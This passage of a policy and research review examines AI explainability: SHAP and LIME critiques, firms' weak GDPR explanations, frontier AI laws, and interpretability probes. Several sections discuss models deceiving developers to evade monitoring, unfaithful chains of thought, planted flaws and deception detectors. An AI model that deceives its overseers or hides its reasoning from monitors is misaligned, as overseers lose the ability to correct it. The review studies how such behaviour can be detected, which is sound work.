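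The marks are expert opinions about the literature, not experimental results. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. They say that the marks have meaning only relative to the other methods in the set and that a high total does not prove compliance. They also found that the ranking held under moderate changes to the legal weights, but this check did not vary the marks themselves.

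SHAP's 5s for faithfulness assume exact calculation, while firms mostly use estimates. Its 4 for stability is hard to reconcile with the result on the large credit dataset, where the leading reason changed in 42.9% of comparisons. Lowering that mark to 2 would reduce SHAP's total from 0.80 to 0.71, just above the 0.68 for a method called Anchors. The first author invented RuleSHAP, another high scorer. No property in the table covers the choice of reference group, so SHAP would score 0.80 whether the bank gave the applicant's income or her debt as the reason.

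The framework helps rule out weak candidates and gives lawyers and engineers a common list to discuss. A firm would be misusing the 0.80 figure if it filed it as evidence about its own explanations, because the exercise did not test the firm's model.

### Exact calculation and simpler models

Better computation can answer some of the criticism of these methods. Exact SHAP values do not change from run to run once the bank has fixed the reference group. They are trivial to calculate for a weighted sum, and fast algorithms exist for decision trees. For an arbitrary model with 10 inputs, calculating each contribution requires 512 combinations of the other inputs. With 40 inputs it requires about 550 billion, so a bank has to estimate. Exact values have no sampling error, but someone still has to choose the reference group, and the result of Günther and colleagues holds for exact values too.

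In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a more drastic proposal, to stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. A post-hoc explanation leaves out part of how the model works and will sometimes mislead, but a bank with an interpretable model can publish the actual rule. The credit score in the example above is such a model, and anyone who reads "one point per thousand of income, minus one per thousand of debt" knows exactly how it decides.

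Yet this same model produced the two conflicting principal reasons. Because the model is interpretable, the bank can describe its rule faithfully, but which reason the letter names as the main one still depends on the comparison group. The applicant can also see both contributions, recalculate them against any group she likes, and work out that 15 points would get her the loan.

The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less accurately. Krishna and colleagues state that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy, and that post-hoc methods are popular largely because they let firms keep that accuracy. Rudin replies that the gap is often negligible for carefully prepared tabular data with meaningful columns, such as credit files. Thackshanaramana's simple and complex models made the same predictions in many cases, which fits Rudin's view but does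 not prove it, because the study deliberately selected cases where the models agreed.

A bank can find out whether it needs an opaque model for its own loans by training a scorecard and a neural network on the same records, then comparing their predictions for borrowers left out of the training data. If the network is clearly better, the bank can estimate the effects of using the scorecard instead, for instance how many more loans would default or how many more good applicants it would turn away. A firm that has never built the simpler model can't claim that it needed an opaque one.

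This comparison is harder when the input is letters and bank statements. Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but argues that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli instead proposes using a language model to read the documents and fill in facts such as income and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that experts have written down in advance, would then reach the conclusion. Leonelli has not tested the design and considers extracting facts from text an unsolved problem. If the language model recorded a temporary contract as unemployment, the network would calculate correctly from a false entry, but the applicant could see that entry and correct it.

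## Do explanation requirements become box-ticking in practice?

A firm can usually choose among several explanations of the same decision, so the value of requiring one depends on how firms make that choice. Critics predict that firms will meet the wording of the requirement and do little more. There is a fair amount of evidence that firms explain automated decisions poorly, but much less evidence that poor explanations have reassured anyone.

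### A right that people must exercise for themselves

*Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) compares explanation rights to the consent that websites collect. Few people read a privacy policy before accepting it and nobody can negotiate it, yet the click protects the company legally. Edwards and Veale feared that explanation rights would create a similar "transparency fallacy". A refused applicant has to find out that an algorithm scored her, request an explanation, understand it and challenge the decision, and most people lack the time, money or expertise. Edwards and Veale add that the explanation may be of little use even to someone who has all three.

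A survey of 835 British consumers supports the premise that few people use the right. Wulf and Seizov (2022), in *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, report that only 4% would accept automated decisions without any human review, but 77% had never felt the need to ask a company how it processed their data, and another 13% did not know that they could. Of the remaining 10%, about 70% were satisfied with the reply. This is some evidence that the right isn't useless, but the question covered any request for personal data, and some of these people may have wanted only a copy of their records.

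Another weakness in the comparison with consent is that someone who clicks "accept" gives the company permission to use her data, whereas someone who receives an explanation gives up nothing and can still contest the decision. The greater danger is that lawmakers who have granted a right to explanation will see less need for other safeguards, which a consumer survey can't test.

Edwards and Veale also suspected that explanations fail the people most likely to ask for them. Someone who requests an explanation has probably received a result that looks wrong to them, and may be unusual in ways the model handles badly. A simplified explanation describes typical cases best. In the earlier CV example, the company's simple rule went wrong only for candidates with long career gaps. Edwards and Veale acknowledged that nobody had studied whether the people who ask for explanations are the ones they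 serve worst.

In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) mainly doubt that explanation works as a remedy. They say that giving people useful information about an algorithm's logic is more feasible than commonly thought. They also looked for other remedies in the GDPR, but some of these depend on individuals too. For example, a person can ask a company to erase her data, but removing one record barely changes a trained model, so a large group would have to ask together.

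### When the explainer expects a dispute

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. A company that sells software for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want correct diagnoses, so the company has an incentive to provide the most informative explanation it can. A bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use its explanation against it, so it would prefer one she can't contest.

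A bank can often find a convenient explanation for a credit decision without lying. On a standard German credit dataset, which describes each person by 20 attributes, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. If some involved an applicant's age and others her savings, the bank could send her one about savings, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had chosen the wrong one. On a breast-cancer dataset, SHAP charts for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from charts for the same type of model trained on random labels.

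Leonelli adds that an applicant who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation that a separate program produced. The bank could admit that the explanation was poor and still stand by its decision.

These experiments show that a firm could choose a convenient explanation, but Bordt and colleagues did not observe any firm doing so. A bank also has its own reasons to look for faults in its model before any dispute arises, because it loses money when it turns away good borrowers. And although the bank may select which counterfactual to send, anyone with access to the model can check whether that counterfactual is correct.

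Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with such access should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing how often it refuses men and women with similar finances. This is good advice for finding discrimination, which a single applicant's letter can rarely reveal. The letters are still useful because applicants have no access to the model, and a written reason commits the bank to a statement that an examiner can later prove false. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to inherently interpretable models, although they knew of no research testing them in an adversarial setting.

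### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how firms can come to define what counts as obeying a law. American civil-rights legislation of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but specified little about what employers had to do. Many wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures. Judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. A 2011 study by Edelman and colleagues of about a thousand federal rulings from 1965 to 1999 found that this deference had grown over time. This can happen even if managers and judges sincerely believe that a grievance office protects employees.

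For the same thing to happen with explanations, the law must be vague, firms must have something visible to show, and officials must accept it. The EU AI Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent" is vague, and firms can buy explanation tools to have something to show. Chung and colleagues looked at commercial tools and judged that most did not engage meaningfully with the underlying model, though they name only two vendors and give no count. One was Arthur AI, a start-up that raised $42 million in 2022 and advertised "in-depth explainability" for image-recognition models. Chung and colleagues had to check its programming reference to learn that the product used LIME, and they found no account of LIME's limitations in the documentation.

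Chung and colleagues describe a "false sense of security" that spreads among three groups. In their account, regulators demand explanations because they assume the technology exists. Companies install an explanation tool and become too confident in their models when the tool's output matches what they expected. The public then trusts the system because the law requires it to be explainable and the seller promises that it is. This account is plausible, but Chung and colleagues did not measure what regulators or companies believed.

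At least once, in the phone-contract case, the Vienna authorities accepted an explanation that a court had already found inadequate. American courts took decades to become deferential in employment law, so it's too early to tell from the few rulings on automated decisions whether European courts will do the same.

### What 100 organisations replied

Wulf and Seizov also tested compliance themselves. With colleagues, they asked 100 organisations whose services they already used, including banks, airlines, online shops and German public bodies, how each used algorithms and automated decisions. Half of the replies arrived within 12 days, but the slowest took 112. One message was enough in 64 cases, while one organisation needed eight. Only 46 replies dealt specifically with the questions. Another 32 repeated or pointed to the privacy policy, and 22 were standard GDPR responses. Including the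 policies, disclosures averaged 2,379 words, and a German newspaper's exceeded 19,000.

The researchers judged 57 replies clear and complete enough to meet the GDPR's general standard for communicating with individuals. They also judged how well each reply described the organisation's use of AI, and found that 18 described it fully, 45 did so partly, 6 were opaque, and 31 reported no such use. At least eight of the 57 acceptable replies must therefore have left out part of what the researchers had asked, because even if all 31 replies reporting no use were among them, at most 18 of the other 26 gave a full description.

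Thirty-five replies were less detailed than the organisation's own privacy policy, 33 were more detailed and 31 were about the same. One online shop replied that third-party cookies were its only automated processing, but its privacy policy listed two other uses.

Wulf and Seizov chose organisations they already dealt with, so the percentages do not represent all companies. They also had no access to the systems and could not check whether the replies were true. An organisation that falsely denied using AI would have counted as one of the 31.

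### What 26 insurers said about their prices

For *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues had volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden ask their own home insurers how they had set the premium. Each of the 26 companies received one request between 2018 and 2021. The companies covered at least 90% of the market in Sweden and a little over 40% in Poland.

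Two insurers never answered, and three answered without naming any factor that affected the price. The other 21 named at least one, most often the customer's address, but none gave a complete list. Few explained how a factor changed the price. A Danish insurer did so in one sentence, telling the customer that people in areas with few burglaries pay less.

Several companies argued that the duty did not apply to them. A Finnish insurer wrote that pricing "is not a decision, but an offer". A Polish insurer said its automated system had only a supporting role. Others cited business secrets. Yet the Danish insurer that gave the clear example about burglaries also denied making automated decisions, so it apparently explained its prices without believing it had to.

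Dexe and colleagues could confidently say that only three of the 26 insurers had broken the law, each by replying late or not at all. They found that the GDPR's language versions differ on when the duty to explain applies. On the narrower reading, it covers only fully automated decisions with significant effects, so some insurers may have told customers more than the law required. The European court's 2025 ruling in the phone-contract case has since made the duty stricter where it applies, so the same letters might be judged more harshly today.

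Dexe and colleagues note that insurers were not yet using much AI, so most of these companies could presumably have explained their prices in detail. The insurers gave vague answers because of commercial secrecy, uncertainty about the law or lack of interest, so better explanation methods would not have helped. Dexe and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Sørum and Presthus, which found that none of 15 consumer companies explained its algorithms when asked.

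### What practitioners expect from the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how companies comply with them. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, asked practitioners what they expected. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they contacted 50 people in law, policy and AI development and interviewed the eight who agreed.

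Some of the eight interviewees expected superficial compliance. One said companies might adopt "easy but ineffective solutions to meet vague legal requirements". Interviewees blamed the lack of a clear standard and a shortage of staff who understood the tools. One said the explanation tool SHAP was too technical for most end users. They wanted specific guidance, rules for each sector, and regulatory sandboxes where companies could test an approach under supervision.

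These are informed predictions from a small group that chose to take part. Several worked for consultancies or AI vendors, which could gain business from more detailed rules. But their forecast fits the behaviour of the insurers, who also faced a vague duty and mostly gave the least demanding kind of answer.

### Courts and regulators that wanted more

Some authorities have refused to accept poor explanations. In March 2021, according to Wulf and Seizov's summary, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on three requests from ride-hailing drivers. One of the companies, Ola, used an algorithm to fine drivers for invalid rides without human involvement, and the court ordered it to disclose the algorithm's logic.

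Uber won its two cases at that stage. In one, the court held that the algorithm matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough. The other concerned drivers Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber's privacy statement described such decisions as fully automatic, but Uber told the court that people were substantially involved in the EU and the UK. The drivers did not dispute this, and the court accepted it. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed the Uber rulings and judged the human involvement in the dismissals to be little more than symbolic.

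A month later, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over an automated refusal of a credit card. The customer, who had a good credit record and a high income, asked for the reasons, but the bank described its scoring only in general terms and would not say why it considered this person a poor risk.

These decisions show that authorities sometimes reject generic replies and nominal human review. But the Berlin commissioner could tell that the bank's answer was empty just by reading it. None of these authorities had to decide whether a specific, plausible reason was false. The court in the phone-contract case did suspect a false account, but only because it contradicted the refusal. Enforcement so far has therefore worked mostly against missing or vague explanations, and a firm could respond with letters that are more specific but no more accurate.

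### Was anyone falsely reassured?

A poor reply to a request for an explanation does not necessarily mislead. A customer who is sent 2,000 words of privacy policy may correctly conclude that the company has told her nothing useful. To show false assurance, a researcher would have to find that an explanation made someone more confident than the facts justified.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments on people who work with AI tools. In the fraud-detection study mentioned earlier, explanations made analysts less accurate. Chung and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which explanations led users to rely more on an AI system regardless of how well it performed. But the people in these experiments used explanations to decide whether to follow the system's advice, which is a different task from reading a refusal letter or supervising a bank.

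The evidence on people affected by decisions is only indirect. Most of the British consumers who had requested information were satisfied, but Wulf and Seizov did not compare their satisfaction with the quality of the information they received. Dexe and colleagues did not study how the insurance customers reacted, and suggest that further research should. They also give a reason why people might be content with a thin explanation. A customer who reads that her address affects her premium can guess that burglaries and floods are probably involved. If she is right, the short answer has informed her well. But the insurer may be using her address to estimate whether she will switch to a competitor, in which case her guess has falsely reassured her.

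The Vienna authorities' decision is a documented case of officials accepting too little explanation, and the 2021 Uber ruling is arguably another. Both came to light because someone appealed. Similar mistakes in cases nobody pursued would leave no public record, so two known examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### When a duty to explain works

Defenders of explanation duties, whose arguments Gyevnar and colleagues summarise, say that critics judge the explanation given to an individual in isolation. Margot Kaminski describes that explanation as only one of several layers of transparency in the GDPR. Bryan Casey and colleagues put more weight on audits and on rules that require companies to build data protection into their systems from the start. Emre Bayamlıoğlu argues that the right to contest a decision should determine what a company has to explain. By that standard,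 even a clearly written explanation fails if it gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

Gyevnar and colleagues also draw on the argument that if people are entitled to reasons when a human official makes a decision that significantly affects them, an organisation should not be able to remove that entitlement by buying software. This is a strong reason to keep the duty to explain even where compliance is poor, but it does not show that the explanations are accurate.

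Another defence is that a duty to explain pushes firms to abandon models they can't explain. Chung and colleagues credit the American rule on loan refusals with this effect, but they infer it from the wording of the rule and cite no lender that dropped a model because of it. The popularity of SHAP among financial firms suggests that many have kept complex models and added an explanation tool.

The Ola drivers and the insurance customers relied on the same article of the GDPR, with very different results. Ola's algorithm had plainly taken money from the drivers without human involvement, so the company could not easily argue that the duty to explain did not apply. The drivers had enough at stake to sue, and a court could order Ola to answer. The insurance customers asked about a price they had already accepted. Their insurers could say that no automated decision had taken place, and they faced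 no consequences for a vague reply. The duty works best when a firm cannot avoid it by how it defines a decision, and when someone has the motive and the means to challenge a bad answer.

Even under those conditions, a court may obtain only an account of the algorithm. To find out whether the account is true, someone has to compare it with what the system does. An examiner can do this by querying the model. Applicants can do a little of it themselves, and Bordt and colleagues mention that people could collect their decisions and explanations and compare them. A candidate rejected by the CV screener would learn nothing from a letter that gave "employment history and skills" as the reason. But if a trade union gathered 200 such letters along with the CVs, it might notice that candidates with long career gaps were rejected far more often than others with similar skills, although no letter mentioned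 a gap.

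## Do government plans and frontier AI laws rely on interpretability?

Rules on credit and hiring depend on someone being able to explain a model's decision, but government policy on frontier models depends much less on interpretability. The United States funds research into how these models work, and a growing number of rules require developers to publish how they assess risks. However, California, New York and the EU do not require companies to study a model's internal workings before releasing it, and the main bill in Congress would not either. With no such requirement, there is no risk that developers will treat it as box-ticking. False assurance could still arise if people hear that inspection will soon work and relax too early.

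### The White House's case for research

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, treats the poor understanding of frontier systems mainly as an obstacle to using AI. According to the passage reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a specific output, and "fundamental breakthroughs" could let the country make fuller use of AI in national security work where lives are at stake.

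The White House recommended a research programme under DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. It also recommended making interpretability a priority in the next federal research plan and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. These recommendations place no duty on developers. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the DARPA programme, but one of them, Oscar Delaney, noted that the Plan included relatively little on transparency from American developers.

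Other parts of the Plan received funding first. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (January 2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing, listed up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories and $75 million for open AI models for science. On interpretability, it only repeated the Plan's recommendation.

### AI Forge

DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched the programme, called AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. It gives university teams access to frontier models and large-scale computing for projects lasting up to a year. DARPA told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

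The programme's founding report, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), says that many interpretability methods show only that some feature mattered. DARPA wants evidence of which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. Existing methods also "do not currently scale", because experts have to tailor the analysis to each model. DARPA warns that automating this work could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and dangerous over-trust, so it wants continuous checks on any system that generates explanations.

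DARPA uses "interpretability" more broadly than most researchers do. One of its five interpretability challenges is to trace failures that emerge after long chains of actions, without access to the model's internals. Another is to evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries. A successful AI Forge project on interpretability might therefore reveal nothing about what happens inside a model, though an official who reads about it could easily assume that it does.

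GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes a narrower interpretability agenda for the second round of projects, limited to predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. Evaluating scientific discoveries has moved to a new research area called "AI Assurance", which also covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change.

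### Where model internals appear in the rules

Two American states have passed laws written for frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble SB 53. It applies from January 2027. In Europe, companies can show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models by signing a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

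Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. The main proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating its own draft bill.

| Text | Interpretability or explainability | Model internals and reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
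| SB 53 | No duty | Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft |
| RAISE Act | No duty | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Lists poor explainability as a possible source of risk, but requires no interpretability research | Gives outside evaluators access to chains of thought, and evaluation teams access to internal data where appropriate |
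| FRONTIER Act | No mention | Covers the security of weights, and mentions "internal representations" once, in a rule on models derived from a banned one |
| Anthropic's draft | Absent from the duties the company described | Also absent from that description |

The American texts mostly treat a model's internals as property for the developer to protect. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. A company could describe its interpretability work in these documents, but it could also comply without mentioning it.

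One duty does depend on developers noticing when a model deceives them. SB 53 requires them to report such deception if the model used it to get around their controls or monitoring, it happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act contains almost the same definition and gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. Developers can only report deception they notice, so a year without reports could mean that the models behaved well or that developers lacked the means to catch them.

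### Chains of thought in the EU code

The EU code comes closer to using evidence from inside a model. Companies that sign it agree to let independent evaluators read the chains of thought of their most capable models, if those models produce them. Evaluation teams should also get access, as appropriate, to activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. The code includes ways of making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent among its examples of emerging safeguards.

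This access is valuable because outsiders otherwise often see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. But the code does not require the company to show that the reasoning is faithful. In the experiments with planted hints, reasoning models often did not mention the hint that had influenced them. An evaluator who finds nothing alarming in a chain of thought therefore still needs other tests to find out whether it reflects what drove the model's actions.

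O'Brien and Guest, two of the IAPS researchers, suggest that the United States and China could agree to preserve AI systems' reasoning in human language, because it makes current systems comparatively easy to control. Developers could train this feature away, so a rule that depends on chains of thought could lose its value even if everyone followed it.

### How the FRONTIER Act could let interpretability in

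Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July 2026. The bill takes up one part of the Great American AI Act, a wider draft the two released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would report on the developer's safeguards at least every six months. To get a licence, the organisation would have to submit the benchmarks, technologies and methods it plans to use. These could include interpretability tools. The developer would have to give the organisation access to systems and any other information "reasonably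 necessary" for the assessment. The government could revoke the licence if new technology made the organisation's methods obsolete.

The assessments could therefore include interpretability as it improves, without Congress having to decide in advance when it works. The weakness is that a developer could argue that access to activations is not reasonably necessary. The organisation would at least have to disclose in its report any material limit on its access.

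The bill also has an unusually direct rule against misleading statements. A developer may not knowingly "convey a false impression" in the report it publishes with a new model. Suppose a company writes that it looked inside its model and found no sign of deception, although it knows that it examined only a small part. That statement could break the rule even though it is literally true. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect a company that sincerely overrated its tools. False assurance about frontier models may well come from such overconfidence, which the rule would not cover.

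Verification organisations would have mixed incentives. They would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. But an organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

If the bill passed, states could not easily fill the gap on interpretability. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the bill's limits on state law target statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits for catastrophic risk, including requirements to give an assessor model weights or other technical materials. A new state requirement that developers let outside experts inspect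 a model's internals for signs of such a risk would conflict with this clause.

Other bills focus on reporting. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one that would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that a bipartisan group of senators had proposed disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

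Anthropic's draft would require testing, public reporting of the findings, independent evaluation and a security programme, a spokesperson told the news agency AFP. The government could, with a judge's approval, block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

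### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires explanations for "high-impact" AI in areas such as loan screening and health care. Companies must have a plan for explaining a system's results and the main criteria behind them, and for giving an overview of the training data, as far as this is technically feasible. A separate article requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks over the lifetime of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but does not mention explanations.

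The words "technically feasible" in the Korean law reduce what a company must explain when its model is opaque. By contrast, the European court held in the phone-contract case that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The Korean wording better reflects how hard neural networks are to explain, but it gives companies less reason to avoid using them.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, goes much further. It calls on developers to keep improving explainability and to give faithful explanations of a system's internal structure, reasoning and outputs, meaning explanations that accurately reflect how the system produced its results. It makes no exception for the largest models. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. If it became binding in its present form, developers of frontier models would have to either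 admit that they could not comply or file descriptions that nobody could verify.

### Amodei's proposal

The best-known policy case for interpretability is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It argues that many of the risks of AI are hard to deal with because nobody can see how the models work. Developers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive, and they can't rely on asking it, because a deceptive model could lie. This opacity has also made it hard for people who worry about deceptive AI to produce conclusive evidence of it. Amodei adds that opacity keeps AI out of some markets, including mortgage decisions, where the law requires explanations.

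He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems. By his account, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found at most about 3%. In one test, a team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

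Despite this enthusiasm, Amodei opposed making such scans compulsory "at least at this stage", because it was unclear what a law should tell companies to do. He asked governments for two other things:

- Companies should have to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. They could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly.
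- Export controls on advanced chips should slow China down. Democracies could then spend part of a one- or two-year lead on making interpretability work before they built the most powerful systems.

Amodei's argument against compulsory scans is sound, even though his company sells AI models and so has an interest in disclosure rules that are lighter than mandates and in controls that hold back foreign rivals. A legal duty to scan with an unproven tool would reward whoever produced the most reassuring report. If the law also made release conditional on a clean scan, developers would be tempted to train their models to produce one. Amodei, who compares interpretability to a hidden exam, warns against training models on scan results because the scans would then no longer give independent evidence.

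California and New York have since adopted disclosure rules without the item on interpretability, and the FRONTIER Act also omits it. The omission matters because such a requirement would be easy to follow and hard to satisfy with vague statements. A company would have to say whether it had used interpretability and, if so, describe what it did.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He strongly bet that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, it would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He also thought that systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If Anthropic missed its goal and his bet held, reliable diagnosis could come years after the systems that most needed it.

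That order now looks more likely. With 2027 a few weeks away, interpretability methods can detect some planted and natural problems but do not meet the goal. DARPA consulted eight leading frontier companies in January 2026, and in June it still spoke of moving from academic proofs of concept to tools that operators could use. But the deadline might mean the end of 2027, which would leave another year, and progress in this field has sometimes been sudden.

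Amodei has since become more worried about how fast AI is advancing. In the essay, he doubted that companies could slow down, even within democratic countries. In September 2026, according to New Vision, he called on the industry to slow down and warned that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet within a year, or even six months.

### Does funding a remedy create false assurance?

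The Action Plan has a good defence against this charge. The White House wrote that people do not understand frontier systems and that this makes the systems hard to trust when lives are at stake. Anyone who believes that passage should become less confident in AI. DARPA then warned against fluent but false explanations, which is more than NIST does in its framework's section on explainability. The frontier laws rely on testing, disclosure and audits, so they would still have a basis if interpretability research failed.

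The rest of the Plan supports a less charitable reading. It also calls for faster adoption of AI across government and the military, and for fewer rules on developers. Nothing in the passage on interpretability makes any use of AI wait for the breakthroughs. An IAPS researcher noted that the Pentagon had already announced contracts for frontier systems with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic when the Plan appeared. DARPA describes a need for systems that act, with life-or-death consequences, faster than people can traditionally oversee. An official uneasy about such a system might be reassured that a national programme is working on the problem, but that programme had no active projects in late August.

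DARPA's *AI Forge* page adds some support for this reading, since it presents the research as a way to speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. That aim is reasonable if adoption depends on the results, but it creates false assurance if the programme's existence is enough to justify adoption.

No public record shows an official citing interpretability research as a reason to approve a system or drop a safeguard, so this remains a risk the Plan creates, not a documented effect. The wording supports the more charitable reading, but the order of events gives some support to the other. The White House could have avoided most of the ambiguity by naming the military uses that should wait until the research succeeds.

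## What can looking inside a frontier model establish today?

Developers inspect frontier models mainly with probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and circuit tracing. Unlike LIME and SHAP, these techniques use a model's activations, the numbers inside the network. Researchers can now use them to find real problems, but are much less able to show that a model is free of a problem.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried several of the techniques on one medical task. They gave language models 400 cases, some written by a doctor and others taken from real patients' messages. Physicians judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, so a safe reply would urge prompt action. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, has 28 layers, and each layer represents every word or word fragment as a list of 3,584 numbers. It is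 far smaller than a frontier model, but researchers use the same techniques on both.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It works like a credit scorecard, except that it awards points for numbers inside the network instead of facts about an applicant:

*score = w(1) × h(1) + w(2) × h(2) + … + w(3584) × h(3584) + b*

Each *h* is an activation averaged over the text of the case. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that hazards score high and harmless cases score low.

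The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.2%, which means it scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But Qwen flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) in its replies. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and report a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its behaviour.

The finding shows that a model can contain the information it needs to avoid an error and still make the error. A successful probe shows only that the information is there, and the model may not be using it.

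The size of the gap is much less certain. An AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while a detection rate depends on the alarm threshold, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. A fairer comparison would set the probe's threshold to produce as many false alarms as the model's replies did (40 in 256 harmless cases) and then count the hazards each caught.

The 45.1% figure is also probably too low, because the program that searched the replies for keywords missed some warnings, such as advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version of the program raised the figure to 72.9%, which would reduce the difference to 25 points.

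The mix of cases may have helped the probe too. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real messages. A probe that only distinguished the doctor's writing from the patients' would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe did much better, so it must also respond to the hazards themselves, but it might do worse on real messages alone.

The 53-point figure has already entered policy debate. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) cite it in *The Open-Box Fallacy* to argue that insight into a model's internals should not be the decisive condition for deploying it. Their argument requires only that some gap exist, and according to Basu and colleagues, the better program narrows the gap but does not close it.

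*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measured a related gap in much stronger models. It tested them on cancer cases and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, the written reasoning mentioned the right next step but the final decision did not follow it. The study compared two pieces of text and did not examine activations, so its percentages are not comparable with Basu and colleagues' figure.

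### Probes on new kinds of data

A probe learns from examples, so testing it on similar examples can overstate how well it works. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five probes for deception, three of which scored a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on data similar to their training examples. In that data, the honest and deceptive cases contained identical answers, and only the instructions given to the model made an answer deceptive. On a new dataset with the same design, four of the five still scored above 0.95. On role-play conversations, where the answers themselves were deceptive, the best probe scored only 0.706.

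The drop is not inevitable, since another team's probe scored 0.964 on the role-play data using a larger model, possibly because larger models represent truth and falsehood more distinctly. In *DRIFT* (2026), detectors of false statements mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88 on datasets they had not been trained on, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when also given the model's answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's models perform poorly on very long inputs and on conversations of several turns. A clean result from a probe is therefore informative only for data similar to the data it has been tested on.

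### Sparse autoencoders

Building a probe requires someone to name the problem and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder requires neither. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of features, or patterns of activity, using only a few at a time:

*activations = f(1) × d(1) + f(2) × d(2) + … + error*

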